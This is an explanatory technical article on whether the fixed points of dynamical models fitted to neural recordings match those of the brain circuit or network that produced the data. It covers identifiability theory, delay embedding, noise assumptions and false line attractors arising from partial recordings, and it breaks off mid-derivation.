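# Whether the fixed points of fitted latent dynamical models reflect the system that produced the data

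## What a fixed point of a fitted model is

A latent dynamical model describes the activity of a large network as the product of a few hidden variables that evolve by a fixed rule. Neuroscientists fit such models to recordings from hundreds of neurons, and researchers studying artificial neural networks sometimes fit them to those networks' internal activity. The source system is the brain circuit or artificial network that produced the recording. The fitted model is the dynamical model after researchers have adjusted its parameters until it reproduces the recording. Researchers can inspect the fitted model's equations, which they often can't do with the source system's. They commonly look for fixed points, which are states in which the activity would stay for as long as the input did not change.

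Neuroscientists care about fixed points because many theories of brain function rest on them. Durstewitz, Koppe and Thurm (2023) review several in *Reconstructing Computational Dynamics from Neural Measurements with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Neurons in prefrontal cortex keep firing while an animal holds an item in mind, possibly because the circuit has settled into one of several stable fixed points, one per item. Similar proposals cover the options in a decision, the position of the eyes and the remembered frequency of a vibration. Theorists long explored these ideas in equations they wrote by hand. Researchers can also fit models to recordings, which seems more direct, but Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* that a model can reproduce neural activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics.

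### The general model

Nearly all the models in this literature share one form, which in the notation of Versteeg and colleagues is:

dz/dt = f(z, u),  n = g(z),  y ~ P(y | n)

Here z is the latent state, a short list of numbers. The input u is whatever reaches the circuit from outside, from the senses or other brain areas. The dynamics function f gives the direction and speed at which z moves. The readout g turns the latent state into a predicted firing rate n for each neuron, and the recorded spike counts y scatter randomly around those rates. Many models run in discrete time steps instead, with an update rule z_t = F(z_{t−1}, u_t). In their survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) add a noise term to the update, so the latent state itself is partly random.

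The experimenter records y, sometimes knows part of u, and must infer everything else. If f̂ denotes the dynamics of the fitted model and f those of the source system, the question is whether we can learn anything about the zeros of f from the zeros of f̂.

### Fixed points, stability and time constants

A fixed point z* under a constant input u* satisfies f(z*, u*) = 0 in continuous time, or F(z*, u*) = z* in discrete time. Because the definition includes the input, a statement such as "this circuit has two fixed points" is incomplete unless it specifies the input. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained artificial networks on tasks whose inputs changed in steps, and analysed each stretch of constant input as a separate system with its own fixed points. In one memory task, a ring of fixed points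 held the remembered direction. When the input that told the network to wait dropped to zero, the ring rotated into a position where it drove the output.

Near a fixed point z*, the dynamics are approximately linear, so a small displacement δ from it approximately obeys dδ/dt = Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f at z*. Each eigenvalue λ of J describes one pattern of displacement, which grows or shrinks as e^(λt). If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small displacements shrink to zero and the point is stable, also called an attractor. If some patterns grow and others shrink, the point is a saddle.

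The time constant of a shrinking pattern is −1/Re(λ), the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. In discrete time, stability requires |λ| below 1, and the time constant is 1/|ln|λ|| steps.

A line attractor is the limiting case in which the eigenvalue along one direction is exactly 0 (1 in discrete time). A displacement along that direction neither shrinks nor grows, while in every other direction the state returns to the line. The position along the line can therefore store a graded quantity. An exact line attractor needs perfect tuning, and in practice researchers find approximations. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied networks trained to judge whether a review was favourable. In their main example, about 500 approximate fixed points lay along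 a curve. The slowest pattern of activity persisted for roughly 1,000 words and the next two for roughly 100. The average review was about 175 words long, so over the length of a review the network behaved very much like a true line attractor.

The standard method for finding such points comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). It numerically minimises q(z) = ½|f(z)|², half the squared speed of the state, from many starting states, usually ones the network visited during its task. A state where q is zero is a fixed point, and one where q is small but positive is a slow point, where the dynamics nearly stop.

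Slow points can arise when a change in some parameter makes two fixed points merge and disappear. The flow stays slow where they used to be, and trajectories still funnel through that region. Sussillo and Barak note that in the presence of noise, a fixed point and a very slow point might be indistinguishable. Recorded activity is always noisy, so the data may support only the claim that the circuit is slow in some region, not the stronger claim that it has a fixed point there.

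### A worked example: the one-bit flip-flop

Suppose a circuit has to remember one bit. Brief pulses arrive at random times, some positive and some negative, and the output must match the sign of the latest pulse until the next one comes. A single latent variable can do this:

dz/dt = z − z³ + u

With no input, the right-hand side is zero at z = −1, z = 0 and z = +1. The Jacobian is a single number, 1 − 3z². At −1 and +1 it equals −2, so both points are stable and a small disturbance shrinks with a time constant of half a time unit. At 0 it equals +1, so the point is unstable. A state below 0 moves toward −1 and a state above 0 moves toward +1, so 0 is the boundary between the two stable points, which store the bit.

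The border also determines how large a pulse must be to flip the bit. Starting from −1, a positive pulse has to carry the state past 0 before it ends, or the state returns to −1. A very short pulse moves the state by about its height times its duration, so that product has to exceed 1, the distance between the stable point and the border. During a longer pulse, the dynamics push the state back toward −1, so the product must be larger. For example, a pulse of height 1 must last about 1.4 time units. Below a height of about 0.385, no pulse flips the bit, however long it lasts. At that height, the negative stable point and the unstable point merge and vanish, and under any stronger constant input the system has one fixed point instead of three.

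If the unstable point moves from 0 to 0.5 and the stable points stay at −1 and 1, the circuit still rests in the same two places between pulses. But a short positive pulse now has to push the state 1.5 units to flip the bit, and a negative one only 0.5. The position of the unstable point therefore determines how the memory responds to input, even though the state spends almost no time near that point.

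Training can produce the same arrangement in larger networks. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction. When the researchers increased the size of an input pulse in small steps, the trajectory passed closer to one of these saddles until it crossed to the other memory. The remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use, so some fixed points may have nothing to do with the computation, even in a network that works well. A smaller two-bit model, built by hand in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018), has four stable points and eight saddles, and its equations give a threshold for switching between memories.

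### Three settings for the same calculation

Researchers use the same computation to search for fixed points in any network, but what they learn depends on where the network came from.

When researchers are studying the network itself and know its weights, as with the review classifiers, anyone can check a proposed fixed point by substituting it into the network's equations. The remaining errors are numerical, since the search can miss points far from its starting states or stop too early. In *Learning shapes cortical dynamics to enhance integration of relevant sensory input*, for example, simulating the network forward until it settled gave inaccurate estimates of the linearised dynamics, so the researchers switched to a root-finding algorithm.

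In other work, researchers use the network as a hypothesis about the brain. They train it on a task that animals also perform, using the task's inputs and correct outputs but no neural data. They then find its fixed points and propose that the animal's brain uses something similar. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) call this task-based modelling in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task end up with very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. This is decent evidence about what the task requires of networks of this kind, but weaker evidence about cortex. The survey itself classes these models as "functional analogy" because they leave out slow currents, the branching structure of neurons and short-term changes in synapses.

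The remaining setting, which Vyas and colleagues call data modelling, is the only one in which the model is fitted to the source system's recorded activity. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* is a typical example. The researchers built a recurrent network with as many units as they had recorded neurons, between 100 and 200, and gave it inputs that tracked the male's sniffing, mounting and intromission. They adjusted the connections until the network reproduced each neuron's calcium trace, and then searched the trained network for slow points. Anyone with the network's weights can verify that it has these slow points, but attributing them to the hypothalamus is justified only if the fit recovered the circuit's dynamics as well as its traces.

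### The families of models

The form a researcher picks for f limits which fixed points the fitted model can have, whatever the data. The simplest choice is a linear dynamical system, z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t. Under constant input it normally has exactly one fixed point. If A has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, there is either a continuous line (or plane) of fixed points or none. A linear model therefore can't be a flip-flop, which needs two separate stable points. Durstewitz and colleagues note that linear models also can't produce self-sustained oscillations or chaos. Switching linear systems avoid these limits by combining several linear rules with a discrete variable that selects which one applies. In the recurrent version, the latent state influences the switch, so different regions of the state space can have different fixed points.

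Most of the other families are recurrent neural networks. Gated recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, have learned gates that control how much of its previous state each unit keeps from one step to the next. LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems) is a sequential autoencoder. *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* explains that one network reads the spikes of a whole trial and estimates a starting state and, optionally, an input at every moment, and that a second recurrent network runs forward from there to generate the firing rates. In a neural ordinary differential equation, a neural network supplies dz/dt and a numerical solver integrates it in continuous time.

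Two further families make the fixed points easier to find. A low-rank recurrent network restricts the matrix of connections to a few independent patterns, which confines its internally generated dynamics to a few dimensions. A piecewise-linear recurrent network, which Durstewitz (2017), in *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks*, fitted to neural recordings, uses a nonlinearity that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero:

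z_t = Az_{t−1} + W max(z_{t−1}, 0) + Cu_t + h

For any given set of positive units, this equation is linear and can be solved for its fixed point with ordinary algebra, but the number of possible sets doubles with every added unit. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) combines the two restrictions and shows how to find all the fixed points with an amount of computation that grows only polynomially with the number of units. This ensures that the search doesn't miss any fixed points of the fitted model, though the model may still differ from the system that produced the data.

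A flexible model family can represent the source system's fixed points, but it also risks introducing fixed points that the system lacks. Recurrent networks, for example, can approximate practically any dynamics if they have enough units.

### How the inference can fail

A fitted model's latent coordinates may differ from those of the source system, so a comparison of the two has to be based on the number of fixed points, their arrangement, and the dynamics near them.

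The fitted model may lack a fixed point that the source system has. A linear model of the flip-flop will always have this problem, and a flexible model can have it if it underfits. Versteeg and colleagues illustrate this with a model that follows the switch from 0 to 1 correctly but misses the switch back.

The opposite error is a spurious fixed point, which has no counterpart in the source system. In another of their sketches, the fitted model reproduces the true latent activity perfectly but has an extra latent dimension. When the bit goes on and then off again, the state settles away from where it began, at a fixed point that the real circuit does not have. Someone who took this model literally would conclude that the circuit stores a memory of having been switched on.

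A fitted model can also have the right fixed points but the wrong stability or time constants. This error is easy to make for slow dynamics, because the time constant is very sensitive to the eigenvalue. In a model with steps of 10 milliseconds, a disturbance fades with a time constant of about one second if the eigenvalue is 0.99, and about ten seconds if it is 0.999. At 1 the disturbance never fades, and at 1.001 it grows. An error of about one percent in the eigenvalue is therefore enough to confuse a leaky memory with a line attractor or an unstable point.

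These errors can occur together. A fitted model that replaces a line attractor with two isolated stable points loses a continuum of fixed points and also gets the dynamics wrong at the two it keeps, since a state between them drifts in the model but would stay still in the real circuit. When a model infers its inputs as well as its dynamics, it can fit the data well despite any of these errors, because the inferred inputs can produce activity that came from the dynamics in the source system.

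## What data can determine about fixed points in principle

Some of these errors would persist even if an experimenter could record forever without measurement noise and fit the recording exactly. Two fitted models might still produce identical activity but have different fixed points, and no analysis of that activity could then distinguish between them. A property is identifiable within a class of models if any two models in the class that produce the same data agree on it. A broader class contains more models that fit the data, so fewer properties are identifiable within it.

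### Changes of coordinates

The simplest way to build a second model with the same output is to relabel the latent states. Take a model dz/dt = f(z), n = g(z), under constant input, and define w = Φ(z), where Φ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. By the chain rule,

dw/dt = DΦ(z) f(z),  n = g(Φ⁻¹(w)),  with z = Φ⁻¹(w)

Here DΦ is the matrix of derivatives of Φ. The new readout undoes the relabelling, so both models predict the same firing rates at every moment. DΦ is invertible, so dw/dt is zero exactly where f is zero. Each fixed point z* of the first model therefore corresponds to one fixed point Φ(z*) of the second, and the second has no others.

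Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to w gives the new Jacobian, which has two terms:

J_w = DΦ J DΦ⁻¹ + (D²Φ · f) DΦ⁻¹

The array D²Φ holds the second derivatives of Φ and measures how strongly the new coordinates curve. At a fixed point, f = 0, so the second term vanishes and J_w = DΦ J DΦ⁻¹. If v is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, then DΦ v is an eigenvector of J_w with the same eigenvalue. The two models therefore have the same time constants at a fixed point.

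The angles between eigenvectors can change with the choice of coordinates. If J has a full set of real eigenvectors, a linear change of coordinates can make them orthogonal. In non-normal dynamics, non-orthogonal eigenvectors let activity grow temporarily even though every eigenvalue implies decay. A claim of non-normality therefore needs a fixed set of coordinates, such as the firing rates of the recorded neurons.

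Away from a fixed point, the second term of J_w is generally not zero, so the eigenvalues at a slow point depend on the coordinates. Consider

dz₁/dt = 0.01 + z₁²,  dz₂/dt = −0.05 z₂

This system has no fixed point, because z₁ never stops increasing. It is slowest at the origin, where a displacement in z₂ fades with a time constant of 20. Now set w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = z₂e^(4z₁). The first equation stays the same, and the second becomes

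dw₂/dt = (−0.05 + 4(0.01 + w₁²)) w₂

The slow point is still at the origin and its speed is still 0.01, but the eigenvalue for w₂ is −0.01, which gives a time constant of 100. The state drifts along z₁ by 0.01 per time unit. Over that time, the drift stretches the scale of w₂ by about 4 percent, which offsets most of the 5 percent decay. If the 4 were a 6, displacements along w₂ would grow.

The discrepancy is roughly the speed at the slow point times the curvature of Φ. It hardly matters for patterns that decay quickly, but it can matter for eigenvalues close to zero, which are usually why researchers examine slow points. The search method also affects these eigenvalues. The standard search minimises ½|f|², whose gradient is Jᵀf, so at any local minimum where f is not zero, J must have an eigenvalue of exactly 0, whatever the system is. A zero eigenvalue at such a point is therefore no evidence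 of a line attractor. Durations are safer to interpret, since in both versions of the example the state takes about 31 time units to pass from far on one side of the slow point to far on the other.

### Changes that are only continuous

The argument about eigenvalues needs Φ to have a smooth inverse. The function w = z³ is continuous and one-to-one, and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous too, but the cube root has infinite slope at zero. If dz/dt = −z, then

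dw/dt = 3z² · (−z) = −3z³ = −3w

The stable point is still at zero, but its time constant is a third as long. The formula for J_w does not apply because DΦ = 3z² is zero at the fixed point. If a neuron's rate equals z, the second model reproduces it with a cube-root readout.

A continuous change of coordinates can turn an infinite time constant into a finite one. The system dz/dt = −z³ has a stable point at zero with eigenvalue 0, and displacements from it decay more slowly than any exponential. Setting w = e^(−1/(2z²)) for positive z and w = −e^(−1/(2z²)) for negative z gives dw/dt = −w.

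A modeller can rule these cases out by requiring the readout and its inverse to be smooth, but a fit to noisy data can still misestimate the eigenvalue. The change of variable w = z³ + 0.01z meets this requirement, so the eigenvalue at zero stays at −1. But w shrinks at a rate of 2 when z = 0.1 and 2.9 when z = 0.5. If noise keeps the recorded state from settling much closer to zero than z = 0.1, a linear fit around the fixed point will give a time constant well below the true one.

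Continuous changes of coordinates preserve the number of fixed points. They also preserve the number of unstable directions at any fixed point whose eigenvalues all have nonzero real parts. They do not preserve whether states spiral into a stable fixed point or approach it directly.

### Variables that do not reach the readout

All these changes keep the number of fixed points because they match the states of the two models one to one. A latent variable that has no effect on the predicted activity breaks the match. Start with dz/dt = −z and n = g(z), which has one fixed point, and add a variable q with

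dq/dt = q − q³

This is the flip-flop of the previous section without its input. The enlarged model has fixed points at (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1), two stable and one a saddle. The readout still depends on z alone, so the predicted activity does not change. With dq/dt = 0 instead, the model has a line attractor, and with dq/dt = 1 it has no fixed point. Unless the class of models excludes variables that do not affect the predicted activity, the data place no limit on the number of fixed points.

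The usual remedy is to admit only observable models, in which any two different latent states produce different outputs under at least one input. Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, explain that this excludes recurrent networks with a group of units that influences no output, either directly or through other units, since deleting the group would leave the outputs unchanged. They also show that uniqueness requires observability, because without it a network started in two different states can give identical outputs forever.

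This restriction applies only to the fitted model. The brain may well contain a variable like q. If it does, an observable model with one fixed point would correctly describe the part of the circuit that affects the recorded neurons but give the wrong number of fixed points for the whole circuit.

The table lists what each kind of change does to a model without noise. An affine change has the form w = Mz + c, where M is an invertible matrix.

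| Property | Affine change | Smooth change with smooth inverse | Change continuous in both directions | Adding a variable absent from the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed points | Same | Same | Same | Can differ |
| Stability type | Same | Same | Same | Can differ |
| Eigenvalues at a fixed point | Same | Same | Can differ | Old ones remain, new ones join them |
| Eigenvalues at a slow point | Same | Can differ | Can differ | Old ones remain, new ones join them |
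| Position in latent space | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ | Gains a new coordinate |
| Distances between fixed points | Can differ, but ratios along a line stay the same | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Predicted activity at a fixed point | Same | Same | Same | Same |

For the flip-flop, the entry on ratios means that any affine change keeps the unstable point halfway between the two stable ones if it started there, while a smooth change can put it anywhere between them. Based on the last row, one way to compare models with different latent coordinates is to pass each fixed point through its model's readout and compare the predicted firing rates. The three fixed points in the example with q would then coincide.

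### Systems with inputs under the experimenter's control

A property is identifiable if all models that produce the same data share it. The oldest proofs of identifiability assume that the experimenter chooses the input. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag (1993) recall the classical result for linear systems of the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx. If two such systems start at rest and respond identically to every input, an invertible matrix T turns one into the other, replacing A with T⁻¹AT. This preserves the eigenvalues of A, so they are identifiable. The result requires observability and controllability, where a system is controllable if inputs can drive it to every state.

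Their own theorem concerns recurrent networks such as

dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu),  y = Cx

where σ is a nonlinear function, for example tanh, applied to each unit separately. Suppose two such networks start at rest and give the same output for every possible input. For all weights outside a set of measure zero, the networks then have the same number of units and the same weights, up to the order of the units and, for an odd function like tanh, the sign of each. Reordering units and flipping signs leaves distances unchanged, so every property in the table is identifiable except the position itself, which has finitely many versions. The outputs need not include every unit, and one output can be enough.

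A network with a single unit shows why nonlinearity helps determine the weights. Let dx/dt = σ(bu) and y = cx. If the pairs (b₁, c₁) and (b₂, c₂) give the same output for every input, then c₁σ(b₁μ) = c₂σ(b₂μ) for every number μ. Equating the first derivatives at μ = 0 gives c₁b₁ = c₂b₂, and equating the third derivatives gives c₁b₁³ = c₂b₂³. Dividing the second equation by the first gives b₁² = b₂², so the weights agree up to sign. If σ were linear, its third derivative would be zero, and the data would determine only the product cb.

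Albertini and Sontag cite a weaker result for nonlinear systems in general. If two systems respond identically to every input and meet suitable assumptions of controllability and observability, they are related by a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change preserves the number of fixed points, their stability and their time constants, but not the eigenvalues at slow points (second column of the table).

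Agreement on every possible input is a very strong assumption. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports that networks with similar performance on the same task can have very different internal solutions, and that task complexity affects the diversity of their weights and the diversity of their dynamics in opposite directions. These differences are consistent with the theorem, because the networks agree only approximately and only on the inputs that the task includes. Similarly, a model fitted to a recording has to match the source system only under the conditions of the experiment.

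### Delay embedding

Often the experimenter can't control the system's input. Suppose the system runs by itself, and the recording gives a single number h(x) for the state x at each moment, such as one neuron's firing rate. One number can't specify a state with several dimensions, but a stack of n successive values often can. Casdagli, Sauer and Yorke proved in 1991 that if n is more than twice the box-counting dimension d of the set of states that the system occupies, then for almost every choice of h, different states give different stacks. This dimension can be a fraction.

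Sauer (2006) sketches the reasoning for n independent measurements in the slides *Attractor Reconstruction I*. Covering the set with boxes of side ε takes about ε^(−d) boxes, which form about ε^(−2d) pairs. Two boxes land on the same spot in n dimensions with probability about εⁿ. The expected number of collisions is therefore about ε^(n−2d), which goes to zero with ε if n is greater than 2d.

Unlike independent measurements, delays add no information at a fixed point, because every delayed value is the same and the stack is (h, h, …, h). Sauer's version of the theorem therefore requires the set of fixed points to have a dimension below 1/2. A finite set of fixed points meets this condition because its dimension is 0, but a line attractor, which has dimension 1, does not.

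One neuron's rate cannot distinguish every point on a ring of fixed points, like the one that held the remembered direction in Driscoll and colleagues' network. Going around the ring, the rate has to rise and fall back to where it started, so at least two points share the same rate. Adding delays cannot separate them, because the rate stays constant at a fixed point. Recording three neurons is enough to separate all the points for almost every choice of tuning, by the counting argument with d = 1.

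The theorem also requires distinct eigenvalues at each fixed point. If two patterns of displacement fade at exactly the same rate, some combination of them has no first-order effect on h at any time. Recording a single neuron therefore can't reveal that combination, just as it can't reveal the variable q.

If the conditions hold and the states the system occupies form a smooth surface, the stack of delayed values is a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. The number of fixed points on the surface, and their stability and eigenvalues along it, are therefore the same as in the source system, but distances and the eigenvalues at slow points may differ. If the system rests at a stable point, it occupies only that point, so the recording would contain nothing from which to estimate a time constant.

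The reconstruction usually has more dimensions than the system. Tempkin (1999) points out in *Spurious Lyapunov Exponents Computed Using the Eckmann-Ruelle Procedure* that the dynamics exist only on the reconstructed surface. A model fitted in the larger space also defines dynamics off that surface, which produces extra eigenvalues. Tempkin worked with Lyapunov exponents, the average growth rates along a trajectory, which equal the real parts of the eigenvalues at a fixed point. For a system with two exponents, α and β, reconstructed in five dimensions, the standard procedure returns α, β, 2α, 2β and α + β.

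Near a fixed point, the extra eigenvalues come from products of the state variables. If x changes as e^(αt) and y as e^(βt), then x² changes as e^(2αt), y² as e^(2βt) and xy as e^((α+β)t). A curved surface in five dimensions can have these products as coordinates, and a linear fit treats them as separate variables. Around a stable point, the extra eigenvalues imply faster decay than the slowest true eigenvalue and may do little harm. Around a saddle with α = 1 and β = −1, the eigenvalue for xy is 0, which could be mistaken for the neutral direction of a line attractor.

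Real exponents are difficult to tell from spurious ones. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes a test that reverses the recording in time, after which only the real exponents should reappear with the opposite sign. Tempkin's formulas imply that this test fails on noiseless data. The reversed system has exponents −α and −β, so its spurious exponents are −2α, −2β and −(α + β), and all five change sign. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) says that the predicted values of spurious exponents rarely show up in practice, because they depend on scales too small to reach. It also says that exponent estimates are often extremely sensitive to noise, data length and the algorithm's settings.

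Sauer extends the theory to spikes from a neuron that adds up a positive signal from the system and fires whenever the total reaches a threshold. For typical signals, more than 2d successive intervals between spikes determine the system's state, provided that the system has finitely many fixed points. This condition again excludes line attractors. The theorem also assumes that the neuron has no randomness of its own, whereas recorded spikes scatter around the underlying rate.

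### Systems driven by noise

The results so far assume that the latent state follows its rule exactly. Most state-space models add process noise, random kicks to the state itself, and these change what a relabelling can do. Let the state obey

dz = f(z) dt + σ dB

where dB stands for small independent Gaussian kicks. Under a change of coordinates w = Φ(z), Itô's formula (the chain rule for random processes) gives an average velocity of Φ′f + ½σ²Φ″. The second term is there because kicks that are symmetric in z become lopsided in w wherever Φ curves. The zeros of the average velocity can therefore move, and their number can change.

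The flip-flop is an extreme case. For f = z − z³, a Φ with Φ′(z) = exp((z⁴/2 − z²)/σ²) is smooth, has a smooth inverse, and makes the two terms cancel everywhere. The original model has two stable points and constant noise, while the transformed model has no deterministic motion, so every state is a fixed point of its noise-free part and only the strength of its noise varies. For σ = 0.5, this noise is about seven times weaker at the two memory states than halfway between them, so the state stays longer near the memory states. Both models produce the same activity. If the noise may vary freely with the state, even an unlimited recording of every latent variable can't establish that the circuit has two stable points.

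Recent theorems avoid this by assuming that the noise is the same everywhere. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, consider

x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + ε_t,  y_t = g(x_t)

where f is invertible, different states always give different observations, and ε_t is Gaussian with constant covariance. Their method trains an encoder, which maps observations to latent states, together with a dynamics model. Given one observation, the two have to pick out the next one from among many others drawn at random from the recording. The score for a candidate is minus the squared distance between the predicted next state and the candidate's encoded state. With unlimited data and a perfect optimum, they prove that the encoded states equal Lx + b, for some invertible matrix L and offset b, and that the fitted dynamics are the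 true dynamics in those coordinates.

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, prove a similar result for any model with a smooth, invertible readout and constant Gaussian process noise, whatever the training method. Their proof shows what the constant noise contributes. Write x for the current state, x′ for the next one and Q for the noise covariance. Up to a constant, the log-probability of x′ given x is

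−½ (x′ − f(x))ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x′ − f(x))

Differentiating once with respect to x′ and once with respect to x leaves Q⁻¹J(x), which does not depend on x′. Suppose a second model fits equally well and has states ψ(x). The same derivative computed from the second model contains the factor Dψ(x′). The two expressions must agree for every x′, so Dψ must be constant, which makes ψ affine. The argument also requires J(x) to be invertible for at least one x.

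Under these assumptions, everything in the first column of the table is identifiable, including the eigenvalues at slow points. The distance between two fixed points, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is also identifiable, because an affine change transforms the noise along with the states. Tolle and colleagues use interventions to determine the individual latent coordinates too, but counting fixed points and finding their time constants do not require knowing those coordinates.

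Proofs of this kind assume a perfect fit. In simulations by González Laiz and colleagues, the fitted dynamics were accurate for linear systems but not for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. On linear systems, with a million time steps of data, the error in the fitted dynamics matrix was 0.0077, compared with 0.0044 when the researchers supplied the true dynamics and 0.21 for contrastive learning without a dynamics model. For the Lorenz system, they approximated the dynamics with up to 200 linear pieces. The recovered latent states explained 94 percent of the variance of the true ones, but the fitted dynamics were no better than assuming that the state never changes, and over ten steps they were worse, at 34 percent against 56 percent. That assumption makes every state a fixed point, so the accuracy of the latent states was not evidence here that the model's fixed points were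 correct.

Results were better for a simpler system, a damped oscillator with two stable points and a saddle. In *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed this system through a random nonlinear readout and used a model in which the fixed points and their Jacobians are parameters fitted directly. The model recovered all three points with the correct stability.

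### Where real recordings break the assumptions

Neuroscientists can rarely meet the conditions on inputs. The theorem on recurrent networks requires knowing the response to every possible input, and the basic theorems on delay embedding and process noise assume a system with no unknown input. A cortical area receives input from many others throughout a trial, and most of that input is unrecorded. Different combinations of input and dynamics can then fit the same recordings.

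Recordings also omit most neurons, so different states of the circuit may look the same at any one moment. Including earlier time steps, or delays, can make up for part of this. González Laiz and colleagues simulated six latent variables and a readout that carried only one, two or three combinations of them. From single time steps, the recovered states explained 16, 30 and 43 percent of the variance of the true ones. From windows of 100 steps, with a linear readout, they explained 99 percent in all three cases. However, delays can recover only variables that eventually influence the recorded neurons. In a linear system, an invertible dynamics matrix therefore does not guarantee that enough delays will work, although the paper states that it does. If two variables decay independently and only one affects the readout, the matrix is invertible, but no number of delays reveals the other variable.

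Measurement noise is less of a problem in principle. Tolle and colleagues show that unlimited data determine the distribution of the noiseless signal for common kinds of noise, including additive Gaussian noise and Poisson spike counts. This assumes that the modeller knows how the noise behaves, but real neurons fire in bursts or pause after a spike, so their counts are not Poisson. Rosinski and colleagues simulated both effects in 50 neurons that followed an oscillator. Their method makes no assumption about the form of the spiking noise, and it outperformed a method that does, most clearly in predicting the dynamics.

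The assumption of constant Gaussian process noise is harder to replace, because the proofs use it to exclude curved coordinates. The flip-flop example shows what can happen without it. Neuroscientists infer the noise in a latent state from the same recording as the dynamics, with no independent measurement, so a model that wrongly holds the noise constant may account for changes in variability by adding or moving fixed points.

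These theorems also all compare models within a class, and they apply to a brain circuit only if the class contains a correct description of it. Even then, Tolle and colleagues write that "identification holds only where training trajectories visit", and those trajectories may not visit the saddles between memories.

Artificial networks come much closer to the ideal because researchers can record every unit, choose any input, and restart the network from any state as often as they like. Many of these networks have no process noise, but noise is easy to add in software, and González Laiz and colleagues suggest injecting noise of a known form when a system's own noise is unknown.

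## False line attractors from recording only some of the neurons

Earlier time steps can in principle make up for some of the neurons missing from a recording, but common fitting methods may not extract that information. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* using teacher-student tests, in which researchers fit one network to data produced by another whose dynamics they know. They can then compare the time constants and fixed points of the two networks.

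### Two circuits that keep a running total

Their main example is integration. The circuit that holds the eyes still, for instance, has to add up past commands to move them. Both of the networks they compared have the form

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

where z lists the firing rates of D neurons, J holds the connections between them, and b describes how the input u reaches each neuron. A neuron without connections has time constant τ. A real eigenvalue λ of J gives a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), so a line attractor needs an eigenvalue of J equal to 1. Feedback then exactly cancels the leak along one pattern of activity, and that pattern stores the total.

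A feedforward chain stores the total without feedback, as each stage excites the next and then decays. After a brief pulse to the first stage, the activity of stage k is proportional to (t/τ)^(k−1) e^(−t/τ)/(k−1)!, which peaks at time (k−1)τ. The sum over all D stages stays close to its starting value until about Dτ and then falls. A readout that adds the stages can therefore hold a memory for hundreds of τ if the chain is long enough.

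But every eigenvalue of J is zero, so all the chain's time constants equal τ and its only fixed point without input is the silent state. The long memory comes entirely from non-normal dynamics. The stages can also be patterns spread over all the neurons, so the wiring need not look like a chain. Theorists take this circuit seriously because it tolerates small errors in connection strength much better than a line attractor does.

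### A linear model fitted to 5% of the neurons

Qian and colleagues built a 500-neuron version of each circuit. Their line attractor had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and 499 eigenvalues of 0.2, which give time constants of 1,000τ and 1.25τ. In the chain, they added connections from every stage to the last one so that a few patterns would account for most of the activity, as in the line attractor. They recorded 25 neurons from each network for 50τ and fitted a linear model with five latent variables. They also gave the fitting procedure the true input.

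Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. To interpret them, the researchers used the line attractor score, which comes from work on the hypothalamus:

score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants of the fitted model. The earlier work treated a score above 1, meaning τ₁ is more than twice τ₂, as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so τ₁ was more than 64 times τ₂. The correct scores are about 9.6 for the line attractor and 0 for the chain.

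Both fitted models have the correct number of fixed points: each has one, at zero. The model fitted to the chain has the wrong time constant, which leads to an error about fixed points when a researcher mistakes the slow direction for a line attractor.

The researchers also tried delay embedding, but plots of the first two principal components of the delayed recordings did not appear to distinguish the circuits. This is weak evidence that the recordings lack the information needed to tell them apart, because plotting two components discards most of what the delays add.

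### What the fit converges to with unlimited data

To see whether longer recordings would help, Qian and colleagues replaced the input with independent noise of equal strength to every neuron. This is a favourable case, because the noise pushes the network in all directions. The source network now follows τ dz/dt = −z + Bz + ξ, where B holds the true connections and ξ is the noise. The fitted model has the same form, with one unit per recorded neuron and a connection matrix A. The fit chooses the A that best predicts the change in recorded activity from each moment to the next. As the recording gets longer, A converges to

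A = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

- S is the covariance matrix of all D neurons' activity.
- P is a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the d recorded neurons, and Pᵀ is its transpose.
- ρ is the strength of a penalty on large connections, and I is the identity matrix.

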